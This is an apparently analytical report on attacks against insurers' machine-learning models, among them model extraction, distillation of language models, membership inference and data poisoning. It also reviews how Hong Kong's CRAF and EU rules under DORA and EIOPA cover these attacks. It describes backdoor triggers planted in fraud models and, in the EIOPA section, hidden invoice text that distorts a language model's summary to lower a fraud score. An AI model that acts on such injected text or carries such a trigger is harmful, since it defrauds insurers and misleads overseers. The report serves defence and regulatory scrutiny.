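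Decision trees don't give equations an attacker can solve, so Tramèr and colleagues used each answer and its confidence score to identify a branch of the tree, then changed the inputs one at a time to see when the branch changed. Their target closest to an insurance pricing model was Medical Cover, a tree that outputs a number. They recovered it exactly with 5,966 queries, or 1,788 if they could leave fields blank. A quote form that shows a price before the customer has filled in every field could therefore reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

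Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models. This layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. After enough queries, each new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of queries needed to reach that point reveals the length of the list. The attacker can then calculate the layer itself, up to a mathematical transformation that they can't determine.

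| Target | What the researchers recovered | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression on handwritten digits | Whole model | 650 | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression on census incomes | Whole model | 1,485 | $0.15 |
| BigML, decision tree on German credit data | Whole model | 1,150 | Depends on the owner's fee |
| OpenAI's ada | Last layer only | Under 20 million | $4 |
| OpenAI's babbage | Last layer only | Under 40 million | $12 |

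Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the team warned them. The 2016 results are more relevant to insurers, because a pricing model is far closer in size to a small decision tree than to a language model. A real tariff may still be harder to copy than the models in those tests. Insurers often use the customer's address or vehicle registration to look up a flood score or repair cost, and an attacker can't see those values or set them directly.

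Later work has covered the larger tree-based models that insurers use. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents algorithms that provably reconstruct random forests and gradient-boosted trees exactly. They use counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have produced a different result, such as "we would have accepted you with one fewer claim". *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews attacks in which explanations reduced the number of queries needed. An insurer that explains its decisions more fully to customers may therefore make its model easier to copy.

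### Copying language models at scale

An attacker who can't solve for a model's parameters can train a substitute on the model's answers. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Using it to copy another company's model without permission is theft.

AI developers reported several such campaigns in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in other languages. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

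The companies made these attributions themselves and have a commercial interest in them. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September.

The victims were AI developers, but Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that a competitor could also target a custom model tuned for financial data analysis. An insurer's claims assistant, adapted to its own files, would be a similar target. The difference in scale also affects detection, because copying a general-purpose language model takes so many queries that the traffic stands out, while 761 quotes might look like normal traffic for a busy afternoon on an insurer's website.

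### What a model reveals about policyholders

The breaches of US insurers' online quote tools exposed stored personal data directly. A model can also leak what it has learned, even if nobody accesses the stored records.

Membership inference works because models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident answer about a person suggests that their record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained imitation models on similar data. They knew which records each imitation had been trained on, so they could train another model to distinguish outputs for those records from outputs for other records. One of their data sets contained hospital discharge records. The attack worked better on overfitted models, which perform much better on training data than on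 new data.

The harm depends on how the insurer chose the training records. If it trained a pricing model on all its customers, a successful attack reveals only that someone was a customer. A model trained only on people with a particular disease would reveal a diagnosis, and one trained only on claims that investigators considered suspicious would reveal a suspicion of fraud. After a leak, people can change a password but not their medical history.

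Membership inference attacks have been less successful against large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because the models had been trained on very large data sets for only a few passes. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger attack that compares the target with many reference models. It beat guessing, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are only partly reassuring for an insurer that fine-tunes a model with several passes over a few thousand claim files, because a small, repeated data set is easier to memorise.

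Even a fairly accurate attack can be useless against a large population. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and the attack flags 70% of those 100 and 10% of the rest. It flags 70 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about 7% of the people it flags were in the training data. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker is targeting one person and already has reason to suspect that they were included.

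Attackers can also try to recover the training data. Tramèr and colleagues did this with an uncommon type of model that stores some of its training records in its formula. When they reconstructed the model, they also recovered recognisable images of the handwritten digits it was trained on. In another test, they copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people it could identify. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

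The face-recognition result doesn't apply directly to pricing, because each of that model's outputs corresponded to one person, while a price usually reflects a large group. The risk returns if a group is very small. For example, a tree might put three policies in a separate branch, one with a claim of 60,000 euros and two with none, and predict an average cost of 20,000. Anyone who can identify the three policyholders learns that at least one had a large claim. An insurer can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of policies in each branch, which also makes its prices more reliable.

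### Defences at the query interface and in training

Rate limits cap how many queries each user can send. They work against a single careless attacker, but someone with 100 accounts needs fewer than eight quotes from each to collect 761. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those the company banned. Strict limits also hinder brokers and comparison sites, which have good reasons to request many quotes. An insurer could verify each person's identity before giving a price, but some customers would go elsewhere.

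Coarser outputs give an attacker less information per query. When Tramèr and colleagues received only a yes or no from linear models, the exact attack took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as with more detailed outputs. A different method needed 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) shows that under some conditions, decisions alone can reveal all of a linear model except its overall scale. An attacker could then learn that an underwriting model gives age twice the weight of location, but not the size of either weight.

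Withholding detail has helped AI developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut data harvesting by around 90% to 99%. The measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). An insurer can similarly hide a fraud score from claimants, although honest claimants then get less explanation. But it can't hide a price from the person who has to pay it. Rounding prices doesn't help much either, since rounding to the nearest 10 euros would leave every price in the three-quote example unchanged.

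Query monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic lists high volume in a narrow area and highly repetitive prompts as signs of distillation. An insurer might look for a series of quote requests that change one field at a time and never lead to a purchase. Honest shoppers do this too, so a threshold set too low would flag them. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), though customers may still have to pay for a blocked request. At an error rate of 0.1%, an insurer that receives a million quote requests a year would wrongly block 1,000 of them.

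The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of distilling a model. For an insurer, this would mean deliberately quoting wrong prices to people it suspects, some of whom would be real customers. That could easily break rules on fair treatment, so blocking the request or asking for identification seems safer.

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. The developer adds calibrated random noise during training. Including or excluding any one person then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε measures the possible leak. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and an attacker who begins with a 50% belief that someone was in the data can't justifiably raise it above 73%. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, which guarantees very little.

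The noise added by differential privacy makes predictions less accurate, and accuracy tends to suffer most for rare risks, where the model has few records to learn from. An insurer with 40 policies on vintage motorcycles might have to price them more crudely. Differential privacy also does not protect the tariff, since three quotes would still reveal whatever factors the model had learned.

Watermarking means building a distinctive pattern into a model's answers so that the owner can recognise a copy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) classes it as a reactive measure, because it can help prove copying but doesn't prevent it. An insurer could charge slightly odd prices for a few unusual combinations of customer characteristics and check whether a rival's tariff repeats them. Customers with those combinations would pay the wrong price, though, and an attacker who calculated the tariff from 41 quotes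 would probably never encounter the odd prices.

### Whether a stolen pricing model matters

Copying a pricing model arguably does little harm, because insurers already show their prices to anyone who asks. Many US states also require insurers to file their rates, and the public can often read the filings. If a public filing contains every pricing factor, a rival has no reason to collect quotes to work out the model.

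The objection is mostly right about simple tariffs. Suppose young city drivers pay 1,170 euros each. The cautious half cost the insurer 900 each and the rest cost 1,300. If a rival can identify the cautious drivers and offers them cover for 1,000, the first insurer keeps the others and loses 130 euros on each. The rival needs only one quote and its own data on who drives carefully to do this. A full copy of the tariff would help it search thousands of groups for similar opportunities, but the copy would contain only prices, not the underlying costs, and would go out of date when the insurer changed its rates.

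The objection is much weaker for models that insurers don't publish. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a fraud detector depends on secrecy, because someone who knows the model can often evade it. With a copy, a fraud ring can test thousands of versions of a false claim on its own computer and submit only one that passes, so the failed attempts never appear in the insurer's logs. Nassiri and colleagues prepared their manipulated inputs this way.

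Leakage of personal data can still cause harm when an insurer's tariff is public. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that an attacker can study a copied model offline and use it to extract data, where the original system's access controls and usage limits don't apply. A model trained on medical claims may contain a great deal of extractable data, while a filed table of age and postcode factors contains little. An insurer with a limited security budget should therefore protect its fraud and health models before its motor tariff.

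## Hong Kong's Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework

Insurers in Hong Kong assess themselves against up to 221 control principles, which are published, so anyone can check whether they would protect a fraud or health model. The principles are set out in the Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework (CRAF), an appendix to the Insurance Authority's *Guideline on Cybersecurity* (GL20). The current version of GL20 took effect on 1 January 2025. The CRAF also contains a questionnaire on inherent risk and the rules for scoring the questionnaire and the control principles.

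### Scope and legal force

GL20 applies to all authorized insurers except captives, which insure their own corporate group, and marine mutuals, through which shipowners insure one another. The CRAF also exempts Lloyd's, special purpose insurers, and insurers that have stopped taking new business in Hong Kong and are running off their old policies. These three groups must still follow GL20 itself, which calls for a board-endorsed cybersecurity strategy, annual tests of the whole cybersecurity framework and an annual incident drill. For the insurers it applies to, the CRAF covers all the systems, processes and people that support their Hong Kong business, including anything in the cloud.

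The guideline does not have the force of law, and breaching it does not in itself expose an insurer to legal proceedings. But the Insurance Authority can consider a breach when it judges whether directors and controllers are fit to run an insurer, or whether an insurer has harmed policyholders' interests. Directors therefore have a strong personal reason to treat the guideline as binding.

The definitions are broad enough to include AI. A "system" means any data, hardware, software, network or other component of an insurer's IT infrastructure, which covers a fraud model and the claims data used to train it. A "cybersecurity incident" includes malicious modification of data and abuse of information systems, so data poisoning could qualify.

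The duty to report incidents is narrower. Insurers must report an incident within 72 hours of detecting it, but only if it has a severe and widespread impact on operations or materially affects service to policyholders. A fraud ring that trains an insurer's model to approve its claims may cause neither, because honest customers still get paid on time. Copying a pricing model through the quotation page doesn't disrupt operations or service. Insurers probably wouldn't have to report either attack.

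### Forty ratings and a counting rule

The inherent-risk questionnaire has 40 criteria in five categories. An insurer rates itself low, medium or high on each.

| Category | Number of criteria | Example | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies and connection types | 14 | Outside cloud computing for critical activities | None | Private cloud only | Public or hybrid cloud |
| Delivery channels | 8 | Mobile application | None | Information only | Transactions or payments |
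| Products and technology services | 4 | Share of claims made online | 0% | 1% to 25% | 26% or more |
| Organizational characteristics | 8 | Employees supporting Hong Kong business | 0 to 14 | 15 to 50 | 51 or more |
| External threats | 6 | Attempted attacks in the last 12 months | 0 | 1 to 25 | 26 or more |

The overall rating is usually the level that appears most often, but an insurer is low-risk overall only if its low ratings outnumber its medium and high ratings combined. If medium and high tie for first place, the overall rating is high. If low ties with either of them, the rating is medium.

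Insurers leave out criteria that don't apply to them, since rating them low would understate the risk. They may choose a higher overall rating than the calculation gives, but not a lower one. An insurer that chooses a high rating can skip the questionnaire.

All 40 criteria carry the same weight, so a fourth internet connection counts as much as a second successful breach. Some criteria depend on how well an insurer monitors its systems. Attempted attacks include reconnaissance, such as scanning the network for weaknesses, so an insurer that notices these scans rates its risk higher than one that misses them. Few insurers can plausibly rate their phishing risk as low. Lau cited 15,877 cybersecurity incidents across Hong Kong in 2025, 57% of them phishing.

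### What depends on the rating

The overall rating determines how many controls an insurer needs and who can assess them, and it also set the deadline for the first results. The CRAF sorts its control principles into three grades, with 90 at Baseline, 78 at Intermediate and 53 at Advanced. A low-risk insurer needs only the Baseline controls, a medium-risk insurer needs Baseline and Intermediate, and a high-risk insurer needs all three grades.

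| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control principles | 90 | 168 | 221 |
| Simulated attack | No | At least every three years | At least every three years |
| Who can assess the controls | Competent staff or consultants | A person with a listed qualification | A person with a listed qualification |
| Outside validation | Only if the authority asks | If the assessor is on the insurer's staff | If the assessor is on the insurer's staff |
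| First results due | Within 18 months (mid-2026) | Within 18 months (mid-2026) | Within 12 months (end of 2025) |

The simulated attack is a threat-led test, which the CRAF calls Threat Intelligence Based Attack Simulation. The outside validator must also hold a listed qualification and can't be employed by the insurer or another company in its group. All six listed qualifications are general certificates in information security, IT audit or IT risk, and an assessor can hold any of them without having tested a machine-learning model.

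After the first filing, insurers submit results every three years. They send the authority the rating for each risk indicator, the status of each control principle, and a plan with target dates for closing any gaps, which they should normally do before the next assessment. Medium- and high-risk insurers also report the gaps that the simulated attack exposed. A senior executive, the assessors and any validators must sign off the results. An insurer may use a different framework if it satisfies the authority that the controls are comparable.

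Assessors have to check how a control works in practice as well as how the insurer designed it. They sample evidence from at least the previous six months for a first assessment and at least the previous twelve for later ones. For a fraud model, they might sample the approvals for each retraining. These would show whether the right person signed, but not whether the claims used for training were genuine.

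### How a first AI system changes the rating

Only one of the 40 criteria mentions AI. It counts the new technologies an insurer has used for the first time within 12 months, such as blockchain, artificial intelligence, smart contracts, machine learning and robotic process automation. An insurer rates low with none, medium with one, and high with two or more.

Suppose a life insurer has 21 low, 10 medium and 9 high ratings. Its overall rating is low because the low ratings outnumber the 19 medium and high ratings combined. The insurer then introduces its first AI system, a claims model, which moves one rating from low to medium. No other rating changes, because its own staff build the model and run it on existing servers. With 20 low ratings and 20 medium or high ones, the overall rating rises to medium. The insurer must then meet 78 more control principles, use a qualified assessor and undergo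 a simulated attack.

The guideline lists AI and machine learning separately, so a cautious assessor might count the model as two new technologies. The ratings would then be 20, 10 and 10, which still gives a medium rating overall.

A year later, the model is no longer new. If the insurer reassesses itself and nothing else has changed, the criterion falls back to low and the overall rating falls with it. The insurer no longer has to undergo the simulated attack or meet the 78 extra principles, although the same model still decides claims. The model may be more exposed by then, since outsiders have had a year to study its decisions and the insurer may have retrained it on claims they submitted.

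The assessment cycle makes this worse because the Insurance Authority requires an assessment every three years, while the criterion covers only the previous year. An insurer that completed its assessment in mid-2026 and introduced AI that autumn might never count it, because the introduction would be more than a year old by the next assessment in mid-2029. Insurers may reassess after a major change in technology, but the guideline doesn't require it, although the authority can order an extra assessment. An insurer near the threshold also has a reason to delay a launch until just after its assessment.

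Adopting a first AI system doesn't change most insurers' overall ratings. An insurer with 30 low ratings is still rated low overall with 29. A clearly high-risk insurer must already meet all 221 principles, so the AI system doesn't add any. Many of the largest users of AI are probably in this high-risk group, because large insurers tend to score high on staff numbers, premiums and online customers.

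In one unusual case, introducing a new technology can lower an insurer's overall risk rating. One of the guideline's examples has 4 low, 18 medium and 18 high ratings, and the tie makes that insurer high-risk. If it introduced one new technology and that criterion moved from low to medium, it would have 3 low, 19 medium and 18 high ratings. Medium would then be the most common rating, and the insurer would no longer need to meet the 53 Advanced principles unless it chose to keep its high rating. If it introduced a second new technology in the same year, it would have 3 low, 18 medium and 19 high ratings and be high-risk again.

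AI can also affect other criteria indirectly. An insurer that buys a claims assistant may need a new connection to the supplier's systems, a public cloud service and supplier access to customer data. Each of these can raise a rating, and the effect doesn't expire after a year. But these criteria measure the connections around the model, and would apply in much the same way to an outsourced payroll system.

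No criterion measures how many models an insurer runs or how many claims they decide without a person. The criterion on online claims measures how customers submit them, so an insurer that receives every claim by post and lets a model approve them all would rate low on it. An indicator based on the share of decisions that models make would be more useful, because it would stay high as long as the insurer relied on models.

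### The maturity score and accepted risks

The 221 control principles fall into seven domains. The numbers below are what an insurer needs at each overall risk rating.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board oversight, policies, audit, training | 14 | 25 | 36 |
| Identification | Asset inventory, risk assessment | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Protection | Access, networks, data, secure development, changes | 33 | 62 | 73 |
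| Detection | Vulnerability scans, log monitoring, anomalies | 9 | 19 | 27 |
| Response and recovery | Incident plans, restoration, forensics, simulated attack | 18 | 36 | 48 |
| Situational awareness | Collecting and sharing intelligence on threats | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Third-party risk management | External connections, contracts, supplier checks | 6 | 10 | 13 |

The assessor gives each principle one of five statuses. "Implemented" means the insurer has fulfilled it. "Alternative control" means the insurer deals with the risk in another way. "Risk accepted" means it has not fulfilled the principle, but management has formally decided that the remaining risk is low enough to live with. The other two are "not implemented" and "not applicable". The score is then:

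(Nf + Ni + Nr) / Ncp × 100%

Here Nf is the number of principles implemented, Ni the number met by alternative controls, Nr the number of accepted risks, and Ncp the number of applicable principles. An accepted risk therefore adds as much to the score as a working control.

In one example in the guideline, an insurer has implemented 10 of the 15 Baseline principles on access control, has alternative controls for three, has accepted the risk on one and considers one inapplicable. Its score is 14 out of 14, or 100%. If management had recorded the accepted risk as "not implemented", the score would have been 13 out of 14, or 93%.

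That difference matters because an insurer reaches a maturity level only by scoring 100% in every component of the relevant grades. Suppose a medium-risk insurer meets 167 of its 168 principles, and the one it misses is a Baseline principle. Its overall level is "Below Baseline", the lowest of the four. If management accepts the risk, the level rises to "Intermediate", the highest a medium-risk insurer needs, even though its defences have not changed.

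Before accepting a risk, management must consider measures to reduce it, and the assessor must record those measures and the reason for acceptance. The Insurance Authority also sees the status of each principle, so an insurer can't use its overall level to hide accepted risks. But the guideline doesn't limit how many risks an insurer can accept, and only high-risk insurers need clearly defined criteria for accepting risks, with formal endorsement by senior management.

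It is particularly hard for an insurer to judge that a model's remaining risk is "sufficiently low". The insurer can scan an old server for known flaws, but good accuracy is weak evidence that a fraud model has no hidden trigger.

### Which controls could reach a model

None of the 221 principles mentions data poisoning, manipulated inputs, prompt injection, model theft or membership inference. Several general principles could still protect a model if an insurer and its assessor chose to apply them to it.

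All insurers within the CRAF must keep an inventory of their hardware, software, data and systems, whether or not they host these themselves, and review it at least annually. A careful insurer would include each model and its training data, but the principle doesn't require a record of which data trained which model. An insurer that found planted claims in its training data could therefore have a complete inventory and still not know which models to retrain.

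The most useful Baseline principle is probably the one requiring insurers to update their cyber risk assessment regularly to cover the deployment risk of new technologies, products, services and connections. An assessor who understands machine learning could use it to ask who can add records to the training data, or how many quotes one person can request, but an assessor without that knowledge could check only the model's passwords and encryption and consider the principle met.

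The rules on secure development become stricter as an insurer's risk rating rises. Low-risk insurers need only a framework for managing how they develop systems. Medium-risk insurers must also test applications against known types of cyberattack before launch and after significant changes. The guideline's example is the OWASP Top 10, a list of common weaknesses in web applications. "Known types" could include prompt injection or manipulated claims, but the example points testers towards the website around the model. High-risk insurers must also use code reviews or automated code analysis for their riskier applications. These checks are unlikely to find a hidden trigger in a model, because the trigger lies in the numbers the model learned and the code can be faultless.

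Medium- and high-risk insurers must also follow legal and internal requirements on concealing or removing sensitive details in customer data outside live systems. Developers often train models in a separate environment, so this rule could reduce the personal information a model learns and might later reveal.

Change control protects well against tampering with a model's files. All insurers must have a process for approving changes to software and applications, and high-risk insurers must also have tools that detect and block unauthorized changes. Poisoned training data can get past both, because the insurer's own staff request the retraining, the right manager approves it, and the tools correctly treat the new model as an authorized change. An insurer could require a retrained model to pass tests on independently verified claims before approving it, but the CRAF doesn't require this.

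Monitoring could help against model theft. Insurers must review alerts about unusual customer transactions, and an insurer could extend this to quote requests that change one detail at a time. The principle doesn't clearly cover quotes, though, since most never become transactions. The additional rule for high-risk insurers covers customers who log in from places far apart within a short time, a sign of a stolen account.

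The recovery principles assume that an insurer can return to a clean state. The insurer needs backups, and must check that restored systems work as intended and no longer have the weakness that let the attacker in. It also sets a recovery point objective, which limits how much recent data it can lose. For most systems, the newest usable backup is therefore the best choice. But a poisoned model has to be restored from a backup made before the first planted record, and that backup may be many months old.

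### Suppliers and a puzzling reference to "AI data"

The supplier controls mostly apply to third parties that connect to the insurer's network and handle its sensitive or critical data. An insurer must assess such a supplier's cybersecurity before signing a contract and review that assessment regularly afterwards. A company that hosts a claims assistant and receives medical reports clearly qualifies.

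Other AI suppliers may fall outside these controls. If an insurer downloads a pre-trained model and runs it on its own servers, the developer has no connection to the insurer's network and never sees its data. A vendor that sells driving records or property data to the insurer may be outside the controls for the same reason. Both could corrupt the insurer's models by supplying a poisoned model or poisoned data, but the controls largely leave out this risk and deal with suppliers who might leak the insurer's data.

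Component 7.3, on monitoring suppliers, contains the only reference to AI in the control list. One of its Intermediate principles requires a formal programme to oversee third parties that "process, store or transmit sensitive or critical AI data". Read literally, this principle would require medium- and high-risk insurers to supervise outside access to training data, which would be a valuable control.

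The term "AI" in this principle is probably a drafting slip. The principles immediately before and after it use the same phrase with "insurer data", and the guideline's glossary has no entry for "AI". The letters most likely stand for "authorized insurer". Hong Kong's banking regulator uses "AI" for "authorized institution", so the wording might also have come from a banking document. Either way, an assessor has a good argument for applying the principle only to ordinary insurer data.

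### Whether the controls should name attacks on AI

There are good reasons to keep a control list general. Technology changes faster than a three-year assessment cycle, and a principle about new technologies can cover attacks that were unknown when the authority wrote the list. Under GL20, the requirements are not exhaustive, and insurers should adopt whatever measures suit their business. Naming particular defences could make insurers overconfident, since Vassilev and colleagues warned that most defences for machine learning have not been proven to work. About a quarter of Hong Kong insurers had not considered AI in 2025, so items on model security would have been irrelevant to them.

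Adding a few items on AI models would hardly make the CRAF less technology-neutral, because its principles already mention firewalls, wireless networks, removable media and lost mobile phones. *GL20* (Chan, 2024), the circular that introduced the framework, calls it "prescriptive guidelines". Insurers without wireless networks can mark several items "not applicable", and insurers without AI models could do the same for the new items.

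A general list also relies heavily on the assessor, who is not required to have training in machine learning. The scoring rule encourages insurers to focus on listed items, because missing one principle can lower their overall level, while an unlisted weakness does not affect it. An insurer with a limited budget will therefore tend to fix listed items, such as wireless network security, before unlisted weaknesses.

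The case for adding AI items seems stronger, provided they cover basic information and don't prescribe a particular technical defence. An insurer could record who can change its training data, keep an earlier version of each important model, and test new versions on claims that investigators have verified. These measures wouldn't stop every attack, but they would remain useful even if attack techniques changed, and an assessor could check them without specialist knowledge.

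A supervisor can also address AI in a separate document and leave its cybersecurity list unchanged. Singapore's central bank did this on 7 October 2026 by issuing AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, to take effect a year later. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms should manage risks throughout an AI system's life, as well as risks from third-party AI. Mainland China's financial regulator had issued guidance for banks and insurers in June. 李 and 张 (2026), in *银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用指导意见出台*, reported that it contains 32 recommendations, including more robust models, human intervention at key points in high-risk uses, and stronger management of outsourcing, cybersecurity and operational resilience.

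### The promised AI guideline

In April 2026, Lau announced that Hong Kong's Insurance Authority also aimed to issue a separate AI governance guideline for insurers later that year. The guideline would be risk-based and cover accountability, data protection, cybersecurity, disclosure and operational resilience. *Driving Innovation with Balanced Regulation for a Resilient and Sustainable Insurance Sector* (Chan, 2026) also listed the new framework among the authority's plans for 2026.

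In June, the authority's chairman said in *Collaboration for Inclusive Innovation in Insurance* that the authority was revising its guideline on the use of the internet to add a section on AI governance (Yiu, 2026). It had finished consulting the industry and was preparing the final text.

An internet guideline is a slightly odd place for these rules. The existing document is apparently the Insurance Authority's *Guideline on the Use of Internet for Insurance Activities*, which covers matters such as online sales, client privacy and third-party websites. Most of the AI that Hong Kong insurers reported using in 2025 was internal, so the revised guideline will have to go well beyond online business to cover systems such as a fraud model that customers never see. Lau's description of a governance framework suggests that it will.

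The authority's chief executive said at Hong Kong FinTech Week in early November that the framework was coming soon, according to *香港保监局即将推出保险业人工智能管治框架* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) reports that the city's banking regulator had unveiled an AI framework for banks in October. By early December, there was no public sign of the insurance version. Its listed topics include cybersecurity, but the authority has not disclosed whether insurers will have to test for poisoning, limit queries or check where training data came from, or whether the guideline will change CRAF scores.

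Insurers are adopting AI with the authority's encouragement. Its AI Cohort Programme began in August 2025 with seven large insurers and had produced more than 800 use cases by November 2026, according to 金融界. The CRAF's new-technology criterion would reflect very little of this growth, because it treats machine learning as one technology regardless of how many uses an insurer finds for it, and no longer counts it as new after a year.

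The Insurance Authority doesn't appear to have published any results from the first CRAF filings, which could show how insurers are handling the framework. High-risk insurers had to file by the end of 2025 and the rest by mid-2026. Lau's speech in April described the assessment without giving results, and the authority's *Circulars on Regulatory Matters* (2026) listed none as of June. GL20 requires insurers to submit their results to the authority but doesn't provide for publication. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many insurers reached the level expected of them, or how many principles insurers counted as fulfilled by accepting the risk.

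## The European Union's rules and EIOPA's opinion on AI

An insurer in the European Union may have to follow several sets of security rules for a single model. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that insurers run themselves or buy as a service. EIOPA has issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI, and the AI Act sets separate duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. EIOPA's opinion excludes high-risk systems, so which of the two applies depends on the model's purpose. An insurer could therefore have different duties for a model that prices car insurance than for a similar one that prices health insurance.

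### DORA's rules for all technology

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms, although it exempts the smallest insurers. An insurer must keep track of its systems and data, protect them, watch for unusual activity, and maintain tested plans for continuing to operate and restoring data from backups. The insurer's management body is ultimately responsible for meeting these requirements. DORA also requires testing, including threat-led tests for some insurers.

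These duties cover a fraud model and its training data as they cover any other software and data, though none is specific to machine learning. EIOPA cites DORA's articles on risk management, continuity plans and backups as part of the legal basis for its expectations on AI security.

DORA requires insurers to report major technology incidents to their supervisor. The criteria for a major incident include the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption, economic losses and damage to data integrity. A poisoned fraud-detection model that costs an insurer a million euros is therefore more likely to be reportable than it would be in Hong Kong, where the test is the effect on operations and service. The insurer could still treat the loss as ordinary fraud, because DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, and a claim submitted through the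 normal form may not look like one. Copying a tariff by requesting quotes is even less likely to count as a reportable incident.

### How EIOPA applies insurance law to AI

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published on 6 August 2025, explains to national supervisors how to interpret laws mostly written before insurers used much AI. The Opinion doesn't bind insurers directly, but they have good reason to follow it because their supervisors can use it to interpret laws that do, such as DORA and Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' capital and governance.

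The Opinion covers AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the AI Act. The high-risk category includes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor pricing, claims handling and fraud detection normally fall under the Opinion. The Opinion probably also covers a health insurer's fraud model, even one trained on medical claims, because the model neither sets prices nor decides whom to insure.

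Some motor tariffs may not count as AI. EIOPA follows European Commission guidelines that exclude certain long-established methods, such as linear and logistic regression. Europe's actuarial association, AAE (2025), suggested that EIOPA confirm that generalised linear models, which insurers commonly use for pricing, are also outside the definition. The simple multiplicative tariff that an attacker can copy with three quotes is often a generalised linear model. The easiest pricing models to copy may therefore fall outside both sets of AI rules. They are still supervised, because insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they are AI, and DORA covers the systems they run on.

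#### Proportionality

EIOPA expects an insurer to first assess how much each AI system could affect customers and the insurer itself, and then choose controls to match. The criteria include the sensitivity of the data, the number of customers, how far the system acts on its own, and whether it serves customers or is used only internally. The insurer also considers its finances, its legal obligations and whether critical activities depend on the system. For a system with very little impact, EIOPA's expectations are "very limited".

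These criteria measure the harm a failure would do, and none of those in the main text covers how easily an outsider could cause one. An insurer might rate a tool that extracts figures from medical reports as low-risk because it is internal and makes no decisions, even though outsiders write the reports. BETTER FINANCE, which represents users of financial services, argued during the consultation that seemingly trivial internal uses could disrupt services. It wanted insurers to document a proper assessment before treating a system as low-risk. EIOPA expects an assessment of every system the Opinion covers, but accepts a simple one where it anticipates minimal impact.

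#### Models and data from suppliers

An insurer remains responsible for AI it buys. It should obtain adequate information from the supplier about the system's capabilities and limitations and the data used to train and test it. If intellectual property rights limit what the supplier discloses, the insurer can compensate with contract clauses, external audits, or its own testing and monitoring.

Testing can easily miss a hidden trigger, so it is a poor substitute for knowing where the data came from when guarding against poisoning. Under EIOPA's quality standards, purchased data should be complete, accurate and appropriate, as should the insurer's own data. These standards are useful against honest mistakes, but a small genuine claim that carries a trigger can meet all of them.

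#### Metrics and connections

EIOPA says insurers should monitor each system with suitable metrics, such as accuracy and recall. The stated purpose is to detect degraded data or drift, a gradual loss of performance as conditions change. For a fraud model, recall is the share of fraud that it catches, and it is a better guide than accuracy to a hidden trigger. But recall can also miss the trigger unless insurers calculate it on independently verified claims, which EIOPA doesn't ask them to do for either metric.

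EIOPA also says that insurers testing a system should consider its connections to other AI systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange data. Suppose a language model summarises invoices and a fraud model scores the summaries. Hidden text in an invoice could distort the summary and lower the fraud score, and testing each model separately would miss this. However, EIOPA mentions only connections between AI systems, which don't clearly include the interface through which a comparison site requests prices, a likely route for copying a tariff.

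#### Resilience to attacks

The Opinion's main text deals with attacks on models in one sentence. AI systems should resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. To that end, insurers should have up-to-date IT infrastructure and fallback plans that keep their technology running. These measures are much better suited to countering ransomware than data poisoning, which causes no outage to trigger a fallback plan.

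The wording also fits some attacks badly. A policyholder who files claims containing a hidden trigger is authorised to file claims, although a supervisor could reasonably say that nobody authorised the manipulation. Model theft through queries and membership inference don't alter the model, and the Opinion mentions neither. A supervisor could still raise them under an existing duty to safeguard the confidentiality of information, which the Opinion cites.

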